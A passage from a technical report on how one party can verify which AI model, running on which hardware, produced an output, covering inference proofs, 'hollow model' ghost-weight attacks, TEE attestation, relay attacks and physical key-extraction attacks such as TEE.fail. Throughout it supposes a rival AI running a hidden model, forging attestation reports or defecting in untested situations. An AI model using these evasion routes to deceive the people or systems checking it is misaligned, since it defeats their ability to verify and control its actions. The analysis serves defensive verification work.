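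B may be better off rerunning the model than relying on a proof. With W and a similar GPU, B can run the whole-number model over 4,096 tokens in about 1.3 seconds and require an exact match. Sable's proof takes A a minute and a half to produce, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof is worth having if B can't run W, if A needs to hide its input (which Sable doesn't yet allow), or if others have to be convinced later.

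South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the provider answers at once and sends the proof afterwards. This suits a hospital or a court that needs records it can audit. It doesn't suit an order to empty a fund, because B needs the proof before the order takes effect. South and colleagues also let customers demand a proof for any answer they find suspicious, but note that such a proof covers only that answer.

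### Proving only a sample

FlashProve-Next avoids converting the computation to whole numbers. The provider runs its normal software and commits to a record of the computation. The system then picks random pieces of the record and proves that each result is within the rounding error its inputs allow. It samples from three pools: computation on the input, computation on the output, and the choices of output tokens.

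The chance of missing a bad pool follows the same formula as for random reruns. By default, FlashProve-Next aims to catch a provider if at least half of a pool is bad. It takes 105 samples from each pool, so the chance of missing such a pool is at most 2^-105. Even a provider that made 2^64 attempts would succeed with a probability of only about 2^-41. A stricter threshold needs more samples:

| Bad fraction ruled out | Samples from three pools | Proving cost |
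|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

At the default setting, the proved statement would still be true if a provider skipped just under half of the computation in a pool or replaced just under half of the output tokens. This tolerance is reasonable for the frauds FlashProve-Next targets, because a company that secretly uses a cheaper model gets nearly every step wrong.

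A rival might need to change only one token. Suppose A's model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, and A changes a single "no" to "yes". A sample of 105 tokens would miss the change about 90% of the time. If the sample included the change, A could alter a random value in its commitment and draw a new sample. By the same formula, the system would need more than 70,000 samples to rule out one bad token in a thousand, so it would be simpler to prove all 1,000 tokens.

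FlashProve-Next also deliberately does not defend against some cheats designed to exploit its checks. In one, the provider replaces the model's internal results for the earlier part of a text with zeros from some layer onwards, so that the later layers still agree with one another. FlashProve-Next estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the text. It calls such cheats exotic, since an ordinary company would have little reason to develop them. However, a rival AI would have a reason to develop them and might have the skill to do so.

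### Hollow models

Even a proof that covers every step doesn't show how much computation went into the answer. Gong and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap. A provider announces a large model but keeps its weights private, publishing only the architecture and a commitment to them. The provider fills the large architecture with a small model plus "ghost weights", which add parameters but almost no computation.

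A layer of a language model adds two corrections to its input:

```
after attention      = input + (attention result) × W1
after feed-forward   = after attention + (feed-forward result) × W2
```

If W1 and W2 contain only zeros, the layer returns its input unchanged, whatever its other weights are. A provider could set them to zero in 48 of 64 layers and skip those layers when answering customers. Gong and colleagues also describe a way to make a model look wider, in which only a small part of each layer carries real information.

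The proofs remain valid because the full architecture with the committed weights gives the same answers. The provider has to run the full architecture only when it makes a proof, which may happen only for occasional audits. Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system is still sound. Customers were wrong to assume that a proof about a large model implied a large computation.

Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights, and full disclosure removes most of the problem. B can see layers full of zeros or blocks of repeated numbers. Even if B overlooked them, a W that contained them would still behave exactly as B's tests had shown, so B would not be deceived about how A's model acts.

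B could still misjudge how much computing power A has to spare. B might try to rule out a second model by calculating that W must keep A's hardware fully occupied, but if W has a shortcut, A can run W on part of the hardware and use the rest for something else. Zeros in the weights are easy to spot, but A could disguise the redundancy by mixing the numbers together. There is no known general method for showing that a network has no shortcut, so knowing the weights doesn't tell B the least work needed to run them.

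### What B still has to trust

These proofs need no outside witness, but they depend on mathematical assumptions. Sable assumes that its hash function behaves like a source of random numbers that nobody can predict or steer. NanoZK also assumes that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers. With a large quantum computer, A could solve it and forge proofs. These assumptions only have to hold until B has received and checked the proof.

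Some schemes also need a *trusted setup*. Someone generates the system's public parameters from a secret random number and must then destroy the secret, because anyone who kept it could prove false statements. Designers usually reduce this risk with a ceremony in which several people each contribute a secret, and the result is safe as long as at least one of them destroys theirs. A and B could hold such a ceremony without a third party, because B would only have to be sure that it had destroyed its own secret.

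A *transparent setup* uses no secret. NanoZK, Sable and the framework in Yunxiao Wang (2025), *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, all have transparent setups, so the requirement for a secret need not stop two rivals from using these proofs.

B's own computer and checking program matter more in practice. An error in the program could make it accept false proofs even if the mathematics is right. Solberg tested this by forging a calculation in which a number exceeded the prime and wrapped around. The checker rejected the forgery, but accepted it once Solberg removed one limit from the rules. FlashProve proves the soundness of its protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but only tests the programs that carry it out. B should write its own checker or examine every line of someone else's.

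B must also not rely on A for the lookup tables, rounding steps and other constants that a proof refers to along with the weights. Solberg warns that a server that supplies these could choose false tables. B can work out all of them from W and the conversion program.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes one exact statement, and B has to make sure that statement is the one B needs. Suppose A's model writes "I will leave the fund alone unless the price falls", and A delivers only the first six words. Sable's statement includes the rule for when a reply ends, so the shortened reply would fail. Solberg says FlashProve would accept it as a valid shorter reply. Sable also fixes the random seed using a number that B supplies. It requires B to have the whole input, so A can't add a hidden instruction.

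Neither a proof nor a rerun shows B whether A invented the input. If the proof also hides the input, B can't see whether A just told W to repeat the order word for word. The proof should at least show that the hidden input contains B's own messages unaltered.

A can also refuse to produce a proof, claiming that the input pushed a number outside its permitted range. Solberg's whole-number model is undefined for such inputs, so an honest prover has to stop when it meets one. None appeared in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause the problem, but an adversary who knows the weights might find one. B can check A's claim by running W on the input, provided B can see it.

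Even a complete proof of every token doesn't show why A acted. FlashProve-Next describes its guarantee as one about possessing a valid record, regardless of which processor did the computation. So proofs can't rule out M, the model that the reruns failed to detect. M passes B's questions to W and then moves the money through a channel that doesn't require a proof. To rule out M, B needs evidence about the machine that controls the money.

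## Hardware attestation of loaded weights

A proof of inference shows that an output follows from W, but not which machine produced it. *Attestation* gives B evidence about the machine. The machine's processor signs a report of the software that started on it, and B checks the report before relying on anything the machine sends.

The report would be of little use if A could change the software a moment later, so A runs the software in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect a single program in what Intel calls an enclave. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs running as a guest on a host computer. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the host's software never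 receives. A controls the host, so it can switch off this *confidential virtual machine*, but it shouldn't be able to read or alter the machine's memory.

All this depends on the chip maker being honest and on A being unable to break into the chip. Both assumptions are open to doubt, but we accept them for now.

### One attestation from start to finish

A says that a confidential virtual machine on its server runs W. To check this:

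1. A starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes the software present at launch, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its boot settings. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. B sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The virtual machine creates a private key and a matching public key. It hashes the public key together with B's nonce and passes the result to the processor.
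4. The processor puts the measurement and this hash into a report, and signs the report with a key that no software can extract.
5. B checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement. If all three are right, B uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection.

```
report    = measurement, H(nonce, public key)
signature = Sign(chip's private key, report)
```

B has never seen this chip before, so it needs a reason to accept the chip's signature. The maker provides one by signing a certificate for the chip's key, usually through a chain in which each key signs the certificate of the next. B follows the chain back to the maker's root key, which it already knows.

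*SinClave* (2023) explains in its outline of the general protocol that the nonce proves the report is fresh. Without the nonce, A could run W in May, save the report, and send it to B in June while running something else.

The measurement is only a hash, so B has to know what value to expect. B can build the same software from published source code and calculate the measurement itself. If B can't read the source code, it learns from a matching hash only that A is running the same unknown program as before.

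### Binding the report to the connection

In a *relay attack*, A uses two servers. The first runs W in a TEE, and the second runs another model, M, without one. B connects to the second server and sends its nonce. The second server passes the nonce to the first, receives a genuine report, and forwards it to B. If the report contained only the nonce and the measurement, every check would succeed even though B was talking to M.

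The public key in the report prevents it. In the usual method of agreeing on a session key, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a number calculated from it. With very small numbers, where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23:

```
B picks 6 and sends              5^6  mod 23 = 8
The machine picks 15 and sends   5^15 mod 23 = 19
B calculates                     19^6 mod 23 = 2
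The machine calculates           8^15 mod 23 = 2
```

Both sides now share the key 2. Real systems use numbers so large that someone who sees only the two exchanged values, here 8 and 19, can't work out the key. If the report contains a hash of 19, only the machine that picked 15 can complete the connection. The second server can forward the report, but it can't read what B sends next. If it replaces 19 with its own number, that number won't match the hash. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes this binding for SGX and calls it crucial for preventing one machine from masquerading as another.

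The binding fails if the private key leaves the TEE. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that many designs attest a long-lived key that also identifies the service. Anyone who copies that key can receive a client's messages on an ordinary computer and still present valid reports. Their own system attests the number the server chose for the current connection, and the client sends its data only after the check succeeds. They were considering an outsider who steals a key from an honest company, but here A itself might copy the key, so B should confirm in the source code that the program creates its keys inside the TEE and has no way to export them.

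When one program handles B's connection and another produces the report, B needs to know that both are on the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), the program handling the connection sends a nonce, and the TEE that serves the reporting program encrypts it with a key that only TEEs on that machine can derive. If the first program can decrypt the result and finds the nonce it sent, both programs are on the same machine.

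The measurement also doesn't distinguish between two copies of the same program, even if A gives them different data. *SinClave* describes an attack in which an adversary obtains a user's secrets through an enclave the user trusts. B therefore has to check anything that could make one copy behave differently from another.

### Weights that load after launch

The measurement covers what is in memory when the virtual machine starts. The weights of a large model are still on disk at that point, and the program that runs the model reads them later. So a plain report would be the same whether the disk held W or some other model.

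Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs for its customers, published a remedy called Modelwrap. It works in three steps:

1. Modelwrap packs the weights and their configuration files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks of 4 KB and builds a Merkle tree over them, which gives a root hash of 32 bytes.
2. A starts the virtual machine with this root hash among the kernel's boot settings. The measurement covers those settings, so a different root hash would give a different measurement.
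3. Whenever a program reads a block of the disk, a component of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root. If the block doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

If A swaps the disk for one with different weights, the machine can't read it. If A changes the root hash to match the new disk, or removes the check from the kernel, the measurement changes and B notices.

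B computes the expected root hash by running Modelwrap on the weights that A disclosed. Packing the same files always gives the same root hash, so B can use it to connect the report to the exact file it has studied.

In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, the check adds about 0.8% to storage, which matches the design's 32 bytes of hash for every 4,096 bytes of data (0.78%). It also makes loading a model for the first time from a fast disk take about 80% longer. Building the image for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but A has to do that only once. Tinfoil reports no slowdown after loading, because the program no longer reads the disk.

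For the same reason, nothing compares the weights with the root hash once they are in memory. After that, B relies on the TEE to keep A out and on the software inside it not to change the weights.

The software also has to use the weights it loads. A program could load W, ignore it, and send every question to M over the network. Its report would still be accurate, and B would discover the substitution only by reading the source code. B therefore has to examine everything in the image that could affect an answer. Tinfoil makes this easier by using an unmodified version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

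### Extending the protection to GPUs

W does most of its computing on GPUs, which lie outside the processor's TEE. A GPU must compute on unencrypted data, and A controls the wires that carry data to it. NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips introduced protection for both the GPU and this connection. NVIDIA leaves much of the design undocumented, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on one of these chips, the H100, from patents, open-source drivers and experiments.

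NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with hashes of its firmware (its built-in software) to derive the key that signs its reports. Software inside the confidential virtual machine requests a report containing 64 records of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The software checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root key, queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA supplies.

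The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on session keys. The virtual machine encrypts data and writes it to a *bounce buffer*, ordinary memory that both can access. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. A can read the buffer, but its contents are encrypted. The GPU also blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers, the settings a host normally uses to manage it.

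The GPU's report doesn't identify W, so B's evidence about the weights on the GPU comes from a chain: the processor's report identifies the software and the root hash, and that software checks the GPU before sending it the weights. B has to confirm that the software does this check. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver blocks all work until someone switches on a "ready" setting, but users can do this by hand or through the attestation software. A virtual machine that switched the setting on without checking the GPU might be using one in an unsafe state.

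Gu, Valdez and colleagues also found gaps. Some of the data accompanying commands to the GPU's control processor was unencrypted, and a malicious host could alter it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. With the protection on, they read every position in the H100's 16 MB register space, and 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

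### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with confidential computing on and off. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. With confidential computing on, the calculations on each GPU ran at almost full speed, and communication caused nearly all the delay.

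The protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. In a test with a small Qwen model, vLLM divided each step of text generation into about 185 pieces, so the protection added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without it, an increase of about half. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a whole step and submitting it at once. In a synthetic test, this reduced the protected step from 2.41 times the normal duration to 1.04 times.

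The other main slowdown comes from traffic between GPUs. Encryption reduced the speed of these links by 10 to 18%. Better software can't recover that speed, although dividing the model differently can reduce the traffic.

| Workload | Hardware | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | One B200 | About 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
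| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 2,048 tokens | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, replies of 256 tokens | Eight B200s | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 16-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B | HGX B300 server | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |

The last row is the manufacturer's own measurement, from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, did not time attestation or the start of the virtual machine, and they did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

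Even the worst of these overheads is small compared with that of a cryptographic proof. Attestation's overhead is low enough for A to use it for everything it does, provided B trusts the hardware's reports.

### How many GPUs one virtual machine can use

The largest models need several GPUs. A trillion weights of one byte each take up about 1,000 GB, while a B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so a model that size would need at least six B200s.

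Sources disagree about whether the protection covers more than one GPU, largely because NVIDIA added support in stages. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two modes for Hopper. One gives a virtual machine a single protected GPU, and the other gives it all eight GPUs in a server but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. For Blackwell, the paper describes support for up to eight GPUs with encrypted links. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, August 2025, list a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine.

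NVIDIA has since lifted that limit. A user confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked with full encryption under a later driver. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs support this, and NVIDIA now lists up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300.

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software require every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must use all of them. Super Protocol (2026), which tracks the supported hardware, lists Blackwell setups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, so the all-or-nothing rule probably comes from the container software rather than the chips.

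Super Protocol also lists racks of 72 GPUs, for a version of Blackwell and for Rubin, the next generation. Support for existing 72-GPU Blackwell racks, announced on 21 October 2026, works without a confidential virtual machine. The customer has to build and secure the host's operating system and everything that runs on it, which would give B more software to examine.

A model spread over several servers is harder to protect efficiently. Asad and Grunseid explain that the protection blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data must take a slower route through the processor. B would also need a report from every server and evidence that the servers exchange data only with one another.

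### Prompts, adapters and memory

A measurement covers only what was in the image at launch. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, point out that an agent's models, adapters, prompts and tools may come from several suppliers. In their example, an agent that checks financial records uses an outside company's model, an adapter built in-house, and a second agent that fetches documents. An ordinary attestation report gives one hash for the whole virtual machine and doesn't show which of these components the agent used.

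The Omega system measures each component before it can influence the agent, then combines the hashes into one identity for the agent. Repeating every measurement for every action would be slow, so Omega measures the fixed parts of the platform once and afterwards reports only the parts that change. It also keeps a tamper-evident log that links each output to the agent's identity, input and context.

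A could cover its adapters and standing prompt more simply by putting them on the same disk as the weights, under the same root hash. The software would also have to refuse adapters and standing instructions from anywhere else, or A could send new ones over the network later.

A fixed hash can't cover the agent's memory, because the memory changes. But attestation, unlike reruns and proofs, lets B require software that allows only W to write to the memory and that logs every entry. A second model then couldn't insert a false note directly. It could still send W the same falsehood as an ordinary message, and W might write it into memory.

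### Launch state and running state

A report describes how the machine started, but B cares about what the machine does later. The measured software may allow changes after startup, for example through a remote login or an automatic update. B can check the source code for such features and reject software that has them.

A bug would be harder to find. A can study the same source code, and if it discovers a flaw, it might take over the virtual machine by sending it a carefully designed message. The TEE protects the virtual machine from the host, but not from an attacker running code inside it. After a takeover, a new report would still contain the old measurement, because the processor took that measurement at launch.

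NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, although its release notes recommend attesting regularly. Regular reports would reveal that A had restarted the machine with different software, but not that someone had altered the running system.

B can also detect a restart through the session key. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the hardware destroys the keys protecting the virtual machine's memory when the machine shuts down. A session key held only in that memory is then lost too. If the machine can still use the session key, B knows that the virtual machine it checked hasn't restarted. This partly supports the persistence claim, but only up to the latest message. A can switch the machine off at any time, and NVIDIA explicitly excludes that kind of interference from what its design prevents.

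### What attested agents show

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to a working AI agent. A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. Developers may claim to use one when they don't, and they rarely want to publish their whole agent to prove that they do.

Jin and colleagues put an open-source guardrail, with a program that passes all the agent's messages through it, into a TEE run by Amazon. The processor measures these at launch. The developer then loads the private agent, which nobody measures. For each answer, the program requests a report containing

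```
measurement, H(question, answer)
```

The user calculates the expected measurement from the open-source code, hashes the question and answer, and checks whether both results match the report. When Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code, the measurement changed in all 10 trials. The check failed in all 100 trials where they changed one byte of the report and in all 100 where they changed the answer.

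Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Running inside the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25 to 38% slower. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because everything in this kind of TEE has to fit in memory.

The same method could support an execution claim. If the measured program ran W itself, from a disk checked as in Modelwrap, a report on each answer would show that W had produced it. B would have to trust the hardware and understand the program, but would not need to rerun W or see A's private inputs.

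In the experiments, though, the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The attestation report could show that the program called that service, but not which weights the service ran. The claim "This agent runs in a TEE" may therefore apply only to the software around the model.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used missed 46% of unsafe content in their tests. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can test messages against it until some get through. If the program has a flaw, the unmeasured agent might also run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, which the machine can't execute as code.

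B faces a similar risk with W. A correct attestation report can establish that W runs exactly as disclosed, which lets B rely on its study of W. But W may still defect in a situation that B never tested.

A report about one server also doesn't rule out A running M on another server that B doesn't know about. Attestation could partly solve this problem. NVIDIA describes owners sending secrets, such as decryption keys, into a virtual machine only after it has passed attestation. If W received the key to the fund this way, M couldn't use the fund unless A had kept a copy of the key.

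## Trust in the chip maker and resistance to the machine's owner

When B accepts an attestation report, it relies on a *root of trust*, a key or component that the check assumes is sound but does not test. For today's processors, this means trusting the chip maker. B assumes that the maker certified only keys belonging to genuine chips, and that nobody has extracted a key from one. If either assumption is false, someone can sign a report that A's server runs W without running W anywhere.

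### Who could forge a report

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, trace the chain for AMD's server processors. Each chip leaves the factory with a secret seed in its fuses, which are tiny circuit elements that the factory sets permanently. A small security processor on the chip uses the seed to derive the key that signs reports:

```
signing key = derive(seed, firmware version)
```

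AMD certifies this key through a chain of certificates that ends at AMD's root key. AMD also writes the firmware that takes the measurements. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that a TEE's maker knows either the signing key or the secret behind it, so the maker could sign a report that appears to come from a real chip.

Intel's chain has an extra link. A program signed by Intel holds an Intel-certified key, which certifies the key that signs the reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call this program a single source of trust because both SGX and TDX depend on it.

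A GPU's certificate chain ends at NVIDIA's root key, and NVIDIA also signs the GPU's firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, some boards have a controller made by another company, Microchip, that checks the first piece of firmware. The GPU's own start-up code checks the same firmware, so a dishonest controller alone couldn't get false firmware accepted.

Because B's evidence about the GPU depends on the processor's report, anyone who can forge that report can also make false claims about the GPU.

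| Who | How they could produce a false report |
|---|---|
| AMD or Intel | Certify a key that belongs to no real chip, or supply firmware that reports false measurements |
| NVIDIA | Do the same for a GPU, or publish reference values that match altered firmware |
| The factory | Keep copies of the secrets it puts into the chips, or alter the circuits |
| A thief with the maker's root key, or a government that can give the maker orders | Certify a false key |
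| The machine's owner | Extract a signing key from one chip |

B can't settle the matter by asking the maker, because a company that had built in a back door would probably deny it. After Chinese authorities voiced suspicions, NVIDIA said its chips contain no back doors, kill switches or spyware, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

### When the prover owns the machine

Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly to protect a cloud customer from hostile software on the host. Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company usually both runs the host's software and controls the hardware. SEV-SNP's threat model assumes that the company may attack through the software but will not attack the hardware physically. This may be reasonable for a large cloud company that would lose its customers if it were caught. But A may own its server, work on it in private, and gain a fortune from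 one forged report.

In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks on such machines, all of which need physical access to the server. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap, which SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes, and then extended it in TEE.fail.

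| Attack | Products compromised | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | On SGX, the ability to read and change protected memory; on SEV-SNP, the ability to defeat attestation and add back doors to a virtual machine | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestation reports | Under $1,000 |
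| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, keys belonging to a program in a confidential virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

Earlier researchers put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign SGX and TDX reports on any computer, without a TEE. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so that two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection. A could likewise use an extracted key to run M while sending B valid-looking reports about W.

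The attack also weakens the idea of giving the fund's key only to an attested copy of W. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one computer on Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX for privacy, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. They didn't need to forge a report. If W held the fund's key in its protected memory, A might be able to copy the key and give it to M.

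On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted keys from a program inside the virtual machine, but they did not extract the chip's own signing key. A could still answer B from another machine by using the private key for B's encrypted connection.

### How the makers replied

Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks, and that it would not list them in the public register of security flaws. It mentioned that an optional integrity mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

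The underlying weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change this by updating existing chips. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel gave up some protection so that the server version could support up to 1 TB.

AMD later fixed a physical attack that it also considered out of scope. AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run any code on the security processor, which signs reports. The flaw affected four series of EPYC server processors, and AMD had released updates for them by December 2025, eight months before it published the bulletin.

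Two other findings from 2026 required only software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD includes the firmware version in the signing key so that a chip running old firmware can't pass as an updated one. But anyone who has the seed can calculate the key for every version, so A could run old firmware and sign a report that lists the latest version. B's only safe response is to reject all Milan chips.

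The second attack, FABRICKED, let a software adversary read and change a virtual machine's memory. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also used it to forge AMD attestation reports. SEV-SNP is supposed to resist hostile software on the host. So even if A did not tamper with the hardware, B would have to assume that A had no unpublished attack of this kind.

### Checking who holds the machine

One response is to accept reports only from machines kept where the workload's owner can't touch them. *TEE Anchor* does this using each processor's identification number. An organisation such as a cloud company signs the numbers of the processors in its own data centres, and B accepts a report only if the organisation has signed the number in it. In Sakurai's tests this added about 5 milliseconds to each check.

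A key stolen from A's own processor wouldn't pass the check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that processor's number, so A would have to attack a machine inside the organisation's building. AMD already offers cloud companies a signing key that shows which company a report came from, and Intel has a scheme that lets any owner sign for its machines.

All of these schemes make the organisation a trusted third party. If A signs for its own server, B learns only that A has the server. *Attestable Audit* (2026) concludes that after TEE.fail the machine should be hosted by a party with no reason to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies. This may be the best answer available for two ordinary firms, but two AI systems would have to agree on a host that neither could bribe, threaten or break into.

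### Combining reports from rival makers

If two competing makers, Intel and NVIDIA, both had to vouch for A's machine, B would have to trust both, because each vouches only for its own part. Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks attestation reports, can already combine evidence from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. According to Intel, the service checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service.

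A would have to do the whole job twice, on two machines that share no maker, for one honest maker to be enough. The fund would accept an order only if both machines reported that W had produced it. Suppose each maker has a 1% chance of helping A cheat, independently of the other. If the job is split between two makers, the chance that at least one would help is about 2%. Duplicating the job lowers A's chance of cheating to one in 10,000, because both makers would have to help.

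Running the computation on two machines costs at least twice as much, and the machines must produce identical outputs even though they round differently. Cankaya's program for imitating NVIDIA's rounding on ordinary processors might help with the rounding mismatch. None of the attestation systems described here uses duplication, though it doesn't seem to require new science.

The makers may not be independent either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated advanced chip production as of 2023. Two competing designs could therefore come from the same factory. Duplication also does little against A itself. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD machines, so an owner with one of each might need only two cheap attacks instead of one.

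### Open designs and the chips made from them

A public design would let B avoid relying on a maker's secret one. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for the small security component that starts a chip and protects its keys. Anyone can read them, look for back doors, and try to prove that they behave as specified. NVIDIA, by contrast, leaves much of its design undocumented.

Ansari describes FlexHEG, a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to use such a design in AI hardware. The AI chip would remain closed, but a separate "guarantee processor" beside it would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out and sign records of what the chip had done. The open component designs exist, but Ansari says FlexHEG still needs research and development.

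A proof that a chip design is correct applies to the design file. Software converts that file into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout, which a factory builds on silicon. Someone who controls any of these steps could add a circuit that isn't in the file. The proof would still be valid, but B would be dealing with a different chip. The second AI in Stiennon's example has the same problem, because its proof is correct but about the wrong program.

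Testing the finished chip doesn't rule out a hidden circuit that forges reports. Ansari describes a circuit, intended for a remote off-switch, that checks a digital signature using about 40,000 transistors. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, about two million times as many. Suppose a factory added a similar circuit that forged reports only when it received a message with the right signature. The chip would pass every test B could run, because B would have to forge the signature to set the circuit off.

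### Destroying a random sample

B could instead look inside the chips. Examining every layer of a chip destroys it, so B has to examine a random sample, chosen after the factory delivers the chips, and use only the rest.

Suppose B receives 100 chips, picks one at random for A's machine, and destructively examines the other 99. If the factory altered one chip, there is a 1% chance that B picked it. If the factory altered two or more, at least one is among the 99, and a perfect examination finds it. The factory's best chance of success is therefore 1%. If the machine needs ten chips and B destroys the other 90, a single altered chip has a 10% chance of ending up in the machine.

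This would be affordable for a small security chip but very expensive for GPUs. B would no longer have to trust the factory's description of the circuits, but would still need the correct layout to compare the chips with, and microscopes that A hasn't tampered with. Some alterations are also hard to see. For example, changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring.

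Examining a chip under a microscope can't show whether the factory kept a copy of its secret key, even if the circuits are perfect. Ansari reports that Brundage and colleagues include destructive testing of hardware samples in the highest of their four levels of assurance for AI audits, a level they consider not yet feasible.

### Physically unclonable functions

With a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), the factory might not need to put a secret into the chip. A PUF turns the tiny physical differences between chips into a number. For example, when the power comes on, some memory cells settle at 0 and others at 1, in a pattern that varies from chip to chip. The chip can derive its signing key from this pattern each time it needs the key, instead of storing one that someone chose.

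A PUF could also help B recognise a chip. B would record a chip's responses before A took it away and ask for some of them again later. The responses vary slightly with temperature and age, so B would have to allow for a few wrong bits. A different chip would get about half the bits wrong.

B still has to assume that nobody else recorded the responses or learned to predict them. A PUF also identifies a chip without showing what its circuits do, so a chip with a back door would still pass the identity check. And once a program is using a key that the chip derived, A might extract the key from memory, as in TEE.fail.

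Some commercial chips already contain PUFs. Ansari cites a paper in which Arslan considers PUFs promising for identifying AI chips but calls for more research on their security and feasibility.

### Tamper-evident enclosures

The attacks on memory work because A can reach the connection between the processor and its memory. An enclosure around both could either block A's access or show B that A had tried to get in. GPUs already have some of this protection because their memory is in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe it carries a high risk of destroying the chip. This doesn't protect B if A can forge the report from the ordinary processor next to the GPU.

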